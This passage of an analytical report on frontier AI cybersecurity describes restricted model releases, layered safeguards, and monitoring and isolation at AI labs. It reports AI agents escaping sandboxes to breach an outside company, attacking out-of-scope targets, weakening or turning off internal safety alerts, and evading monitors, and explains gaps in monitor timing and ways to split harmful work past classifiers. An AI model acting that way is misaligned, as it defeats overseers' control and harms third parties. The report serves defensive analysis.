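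Attackers may also find some of the same flaws with weaker models. VulnCheck counts more than 1,600 of Anthropic's findings as duplicates, almost all marked since September, and argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to discover it. We don't know how many of the duplicates came from independent discoveries. If most did, secrecy protects an unpatched flaw for less time than we would expect from the gap in capability between models.

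### Machines that never get the patch

No head start is long enough to protect a machine that nobody updates, because its Ti is infinite. Anthropic warns that it counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, even if users have not installed it.

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to make a fake bank website look legitimate to the victim. The library's maintainers have patched it, but each device still needs the update. If a library runs on a billion devices and 1% of them never receive the patch, 10 million remain vulnerable.

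The patch can even make things worse for those 10 million, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. They may be no worse off overall if attackers would have found the flaw anyway. The 45-day wait before publishing details helps people who update slowly, but not those who never update. Owners of machines that are never updated need protections that do not depend on a patch, such as restrictive default settings and a second login step, which Anthropic also recommends.

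Three security groups, the Cloud Security Alliance, SANS and OWASP, wrote in a report cited by CyberScoop that organizations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Finding flaws sooner helps those organizations only if they can also install the fixes.

### From a partner list to an application form

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. But Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, too many for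 it to choose one at a time.

It therefore turned to its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply to use its models with fewer restrictions. At first, the program covered only publicly available models. In August, Anthropic expanded it, opened the restricted Mythos 5 to more defenders, and added a fund of $35 million in usage credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The program has had three levels of access since October 6, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

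| Level | Permitted work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | 2 days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, developing exploits | Up to 75 | 2 weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. The US government helps review applicants for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members receive Specialized Access for current models without a new review. At every access level, Anthropic bans extortion and mass destruction of data, and it normally keeps users' data to look for misuse.

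A company that applies for access after discovering an intruder will probably be too late. The extortionist in Unit 42's September case needed less than 10 hours, and the target for even the fastest decision on an application is two days.

Approval establishes who the applicant is, but someone else may steal the approved account. Until December 15, Defense Access allows digital keys that work for up to seven days, long enough for a thief to develop many exploits. After that date, Anthropic will stop accepting these keys and require logins that resist phishing.

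### One model released as Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released a newer model under two names. The public received Claude Fable 5, with strict safeguards, and a small number of Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, with fewer. When Fable 5's safeguards flag a risky cybersecurity or biology request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Fortune (2026) reports that early data showed this happening in at most 5% of sessions.

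Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Anthropic's own posts suggest an even quicker turnaround. On June 2 it wrote that it did not have the safeguards needed for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It released Fable 5 a week later. The safeguards may have been almost ready, because Anthropic had doubled the staff working on them during the month before the launch. Government and private testers had also spent thousands of hours trying to get around them without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behavior.

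Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone.

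The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several vulnerabilities and, for one of them, write code demonstrating an exploit. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. It also says all eight other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could check it. If the result is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no capability that they couldn't get from other models.

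Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted its order on June 30, ending what Tom's Hardware calls an 18-day standoff, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some American organizations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on June 26. An order prompted by the public version had therefore also kept vetted defenders from using the restricted version for two weeks. They presumably still had Mythos Preview, because the order did not affect Anthropic's other models.

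Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process for doing so. It objected that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. It is drafting a common scale for rating the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft ratings are based on how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easy it is to find and use.

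Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued to separate public and restricted access in September, making Fable 5.1 publicly available and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners.

### The dispute over restricted release

Supporters of wide release argue that most people want a powerful model for work unrelated to hacking. They say that withholding the whole model from these people to prevent a small share of dangerous uses has a large downside, especially if comparable models will soon be available elsewhere. At least 19 in 20 of Fable 5's early sessions never needed the older model, which supports the first part of this argument.

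Strict refusals hinder defenders most, as they did Hugging Face's responders. Anthropic responds by sending blocked requests to a weaker model and offering vetted users more freedom. Wide release also lets far more people look for a bypass. Anthropic thinks making any model completely resistant to bypasses is probably impossible, and relies on making them narrow or expensive and on spotting misuse quickly.

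The main objection to restricted access is that it gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had it from the start, while smaller competitors had to wait. The developers also profit from selling access, so they are not neutral judges of who should get it.

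Anthropic's power to decide who gets access affects more than competition between companies. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for rejecting an organization, including the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible precautions against misuse, but they could leave a legitimate defender without the best tools because of the country it works in. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

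One reply is that organizations outside the program still benefit from its repairs. Firefox's users received Mozilla's 271 fixes without having access to Mythos Preview. This is a good answer for shared software, but it doesn't help a company that needs to search its own private code, or a security firm whose rival can use the model to build better products. Anthropic can also point out that it has replaced invitations with published criteria and that independent researchers can now apply. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large projects of this kind. That would answer the objection better, but Anthropic still makes the decisions, with the US government involved at the highest level.

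The more a model outperforms public ones, the more restricting it hinders attackers and gives the chosen partners an advantage. Amazon's report and AISLE's tests suggest that the gap is often small for finding simple flaws. It was large for writing exploits in the spring of 2026, when Mythos Preview far outscored Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. This favors Anthropic's later approach of restricting exploit development while releasing the model's other capabilities. But that approach can also hinder defenders, who sometimes need a working exploit to convince an overworked maintainer that a flaw is real and should be fixed first.

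## GPT-6 Astra: restricting what a model will do and what it can reach

OpenAI also restricted exploit development when it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Paying ChatGPT customers can use the model, but their version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group can use its fuller functions. Filtering customers' requests would not have been enough, because OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face that July with no customer involved. OpenAI therefore had to restrict its own use of such models too.

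### The Critical level

OpenAI ranks dangerous capabilities under a policy it first published in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company does not release a model at the High level until it has adequate safeguards. For the Critical level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". A model that can attack well-protected systems could do so from inside the laboratory, even if it were never released.

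A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find zero-days and write working exploits for them in many important, well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach it.

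OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests in which Astra had to find software flaws on its own. Experts supervised the work but could not give the model any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build an exploit that escaped the sandbox of a widely used browser. That copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. In the other test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account on a well-protected operating system and took at most 12 hours to find a flaw and use it to gain greater control.

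These times include the search for a flaw, which most of the exploit-writing benchmarks left out. Mythos Preview took up to 18 hours to write its Windows exploits even though researchers had given it the patches. The two models' times are only loosely comparable because the targets differed and Astra could run up to 64 subagents at once, so its 12 hours could include as many as 768 hours of work. But an attacker with unrestricted access to Astra might have a new operating-system exploit within half a day and a browser exploit within two days, though they would still have to deliver the exploit to a victim.

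There is less evidence that Astra can do this to "many" well-protected systems. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for OpenAI, gave it 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is misleading because the model had memorized some of the old flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded with another it had memorized. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 newer flaws, where it still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days it had discovered during the tests.

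The Critical rating looks like a cautious reading of OpenAI's definition. AISI's later results on Zero Energy support the rating, because Astra took over that network when given only a goal, although nobody was defending it.

### A public version and a restricted one

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to organizations in Daybreak, OpenAI's program for vetted security teams, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to get it within days. The public version helps with defensive work such as checking code for mistakes but does not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

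Even the first Daybreak organizations had the full set of safeguards. OpenAI gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to offer those functions more widely through a less restricted setting called Daybreak Blue.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit with ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorized test attacks, the share rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue still has limits, since Astra completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cybersecurity work.

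### How the layers work together

OpenAI has trained the public version of GPT-6 Astra to refuse requests to write exploits, so these requests will usually fail. If the model starts to answer, a fast classifier checks whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity and, if it does, passes it to a slower model, which blocks high-risk answers. For riskier uses, OpenAI also runs activation classifiers, which look for warning signs in the model's internal activity as it writes. These classifiers can hold back the answer while another model checks it.

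OpenAI also looks at the customer's record. If a customer keeps asking for help with exploits, the company can switch the account to a stricter version of the model that refuses most requests that could serve either defense or attack. OpenAI can also withdraw cybersecurity functions or close the account.

Refusals are the easiest layer to measure. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak test, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra, compared with more than 99% from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's attack models designed many of the test prompts to fool earlier models, so a jailbreak built for Astra could work more often.

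If added classifiers miss one in ten of the harmful answers that get past the model's training, they cut the chance of success on one attempt from 8.5% to 0.85%. If OpenAI closes the account after ten attempts, the attacker has about an 8% chance of getting an answer by then. An attacker with ten accounts can make 100 attempts, which raises the chance to 57%. Account checks therefore matter most when stolen or newly opened accounts are hard to obtain.

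The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but the same trick may fool both the model and the classifier. It also counts one harmful answer as success, while a real exploit usually takes many steps, any of which could trigger a block. To avoid being blocked, an attacker can split the work into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several sessions or accounts. OpenAI lists this among the threats it plans for, and it has given the monitors more context for high-risk users so they can recognize such patterns.

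Four private companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has added protections against them. These searches had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which ordinary attackers don't have. One part of the effort took the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a single graphics processor. Few criminals could afford such a search, but they need to find only one jailbreak that OpenAI has missed.

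### What defenders lose

Defenders outside Daybreak Blue can almost never get Astra to produce an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. They can write the exploit by hand or apply for access, but both take time, and an attacker with a less restricted model does not have to wait.

OpenAI warns that the safeguards may also interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity by mistake, particularly when an agent runs for a long time. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review what happened and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's programming interface is simply stopped.

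Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million sessions are malicious, a classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will catch 99 malicious sessions and interrupt 9,999 legitimate ones. OpenAI can reduce the false alarms by checking flagged sessions again with a slower model, which is one reason for its two-stage design. The second check uses more computing power and may let some of the 99 malicious sessions through.

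### Monitoring the model's own actions

Refusals and misuse classifiers mainly protect against customers who try to misuse the model. OpenAI runs a separate monitor to catch Astra acting beyond its instructions. The monitor compares Astra's reasoning and actions with what the user asked for, and can automatically pause or end a session if it detects, for example, an unauthorized transfer of sensitive data.

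The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance, so damage can happen before it reacts. One of OpenAI's APIs has no such monitoring. On another, some requests lack the information the monitor needs to link them into a single session, and for these it can alert the customer but cannot pause the agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to do so in tests.

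OpenAI reports that Astra stays within its instructions more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. When the company placed decoy targets in the test system surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55% of cases and Astra never did. The test covered only two planted services, as the company points out, so it cannot rule out failures elsewhere. AISI did find such failures when it tested Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers off. The model attacked out-of-scope simulated targets in 29.2% of those runs.

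### Limits on the laboratory's own agents

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new rules. The most important is that a single compromised program should not be enough to let an agent reach the internet or another internal network. OpenAI also removed shared services that agents might exploit, like the one the agents used to escape in July.

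Several layers of isolation can be much stronger than one, but they weaken quickly as models improve. OpenAI tested whether its models could break through 22 pieces of software similar to those in its internal systems. GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one and Astra broke through ten. If these rates held for three independent layers, GPT-5.6 Sol would get through all three about once in 10,600 attempts and Astra about once in 11, because a tenfold improvement against each layer multiplies to a thousandfold improvement against all three. OpenAI's real systems have further protections, so the actual chances should be lower, but the calculation shows why a laboratory has to retest its isolation with every new model.

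Limiting credentials helps once an agent has escaped. OpenAI says it has reduced standing privileges, permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them. At Hugging Face, credentials that expired after an hour would have forced the agents to steal new ones during the 11.5 hours before their first command. But the agents could have done that within minutes while the flaw remained open. Narrower permissions would probably have helped more, because one account with excessive permissions gave the agents administrative access.

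The number of agents also matters. Suppose each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping. The chance that at least one escapes is then about 86% with 20,000 agents and 2% with 200. Agents that find a way to communicate can also share what they learn, as they did in July. Capping the number of agents would limit both problems but slow legitimate research that needs many runs.

OpenAI set a time limit on its response for cases where isolation fails. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something suspicious. If the alert concerns an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Pausing within an hour would have been fast enough to stop the July agents long before they reached administrative access, but it would be too slow to prevent the average criminal breakout,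 which takes 29 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

### The summer pauses

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Much of the work with Astra also stopped until OpenAI could move it to systems that met the stricter rules.

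Anthropic responded to its own safety concerns that summer by halting external cybersecurity tests and pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks. Halting the tests removes one way for a model to reach real systems by mistake, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the model can do. A long halt would therefore leave the public more dependent on the company's claims.

### The failure of September 20

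On September 20, a research model in training exploited an error in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited access to the live internet. The model's isolation failed even though OpenAI had been strengthening this protection and the new rules had been in place for weeks.

The monitoring worked much better than it had in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, 11.5 days passed between the agents' first internet access and OpenAI's alert.

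An agent could run about 770 commands in the eighteen minutes before anyone looked at the alert, at the median pace of one every 1.4 seconds in Unit 42's study of real attacks. OpenAI has since built Control Room, which can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order, enough time for another 25 commands. Most of the delay therefore comes from detecting the problem and deciding what to do, which a faster shutdown cannot shorten.

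OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. On September 28, before the halt ended, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

The halt and the earlier two-week pause lasted 25 days in total. AISI estimated in February that models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, if OpenAI had made no progress during those 25 days, its models' time horizon would have been about 11% shorter. That would hardly slow an attacker, and other developers were free to continue. The pauses mainly helped by giving OpenAI time to repair its safeguards.

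### Changes since October

When OpenAI resumed training on October 1, its frontier models no longer had access to the live internet. According to Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, they use a large collection of stored web pages instead. OpenAI made the change after it had swarms of agents try to escape its sandboxes and found several weaknesses.

Complete physical separation from the internet would be stricter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that it would mean stationing research teams at data centers around the world, and he doubts that the extra security would justify the cost. The stored pages are cheaper, but a model might attack the service that hosts them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends testing this service too. OpenAI also proposes activity records that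 nobody can alter and alerts that automatically pause a training run. An automatic pause would not have to wait for a human decision, but it would also stop some harmless runs.

On October 29 OpenAI published more about its monitoring. Inexpensive classifiers examine all activity first, and AI reviewers and investigators look more closely at anything suspicious. The system also sends a reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag. If a misbehaving agent produced 20 separate pieces of unflagged activity, a reviewer would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one, but might not recognize the problem.

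OpenAI also replayed the recorded July attack with the new monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. These figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier timeline, in which the agents reached the internet 76.5 hours before they first obtained Hugging Face's credentials. The replay may have followed a later group of agents. Nobody has published an independent check of the replay, and agents with information about the monitors might have behaved differently. The September escape is better evidence because OpenAI's monitors detected it as it happened.

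AI agents can interfere with monitoring. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened or turned off some of the company's internal alerts while working on two coding tasks.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes OpenAI's protections from training to release. OpenAI acknowledged that sandboxes alone cannot contain its most capable models, and it now also uses virtual machines and separate network and cloud boundaries. OpenAI has fewer protections to rely on once staff begin using a model, because they may give it access to the internet, internal messages and code. It then depends more on the model's own behavior and on live monitoring.

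OpenAI nevertheless kept releasing stronger models. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI found that they resisted jailbreaks less well than before. It made them refuse more high-risk requests, but this only partly solved the problem. Jailbreak resistance does not automatically improve with each new model, so OpenAI has to test it and fix any weaknesses every time.

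### What each measure stops

The table applies these measures to a customer misusing a hosted model, an attacker running an open-weight model, and an agent acting beyond its instructions. OpenAI cannot control an open-weight model on someone else's machine, but the owner of a target can limit any intruder's reach, meaning how far an attack can spread from its starting point.

| Measure | Whom it can stop | What it reduces | What gets past it |
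|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Customer; sometimes an agent | Speed | New jailbreaks; harmful work divided into harmless-looking requests |
| Classifiers | Customer; sometimes an agent | Speed and reach | Tricks that also fool the classifier; work spread over many sessions |
| Account checks | Customer | Speed and number of targets | Stolen, shared or newly opened accounts |
| Restricted release | Customer | Speed and number of targets | Leaked access; comparable models from other developers |
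| Monitoring of actions | Agent; sometimes a customer | Reach | Actions completed before an alert; interfaces with partial coverage |
| Network isolation | Agent; any intruder, if the target uses it | Reach | Configuration errors; unknown flaws in connected services |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | All three, if the target uses them | Speed and reach | Repeated theft; accounts with too much power |
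| Limits on the number of agents | Agent; customer of a hosted model | Speed and number of targets | One capable agent; attackers using their own machines |
| Automatic shutdown | Agent; customer of a hosted model | Reach | Activity that no monitor flags; damage done before the alarm |
| Training pauses | Agent in training | Reach, while the pause lasts | Models already in use; developers who do not pause |
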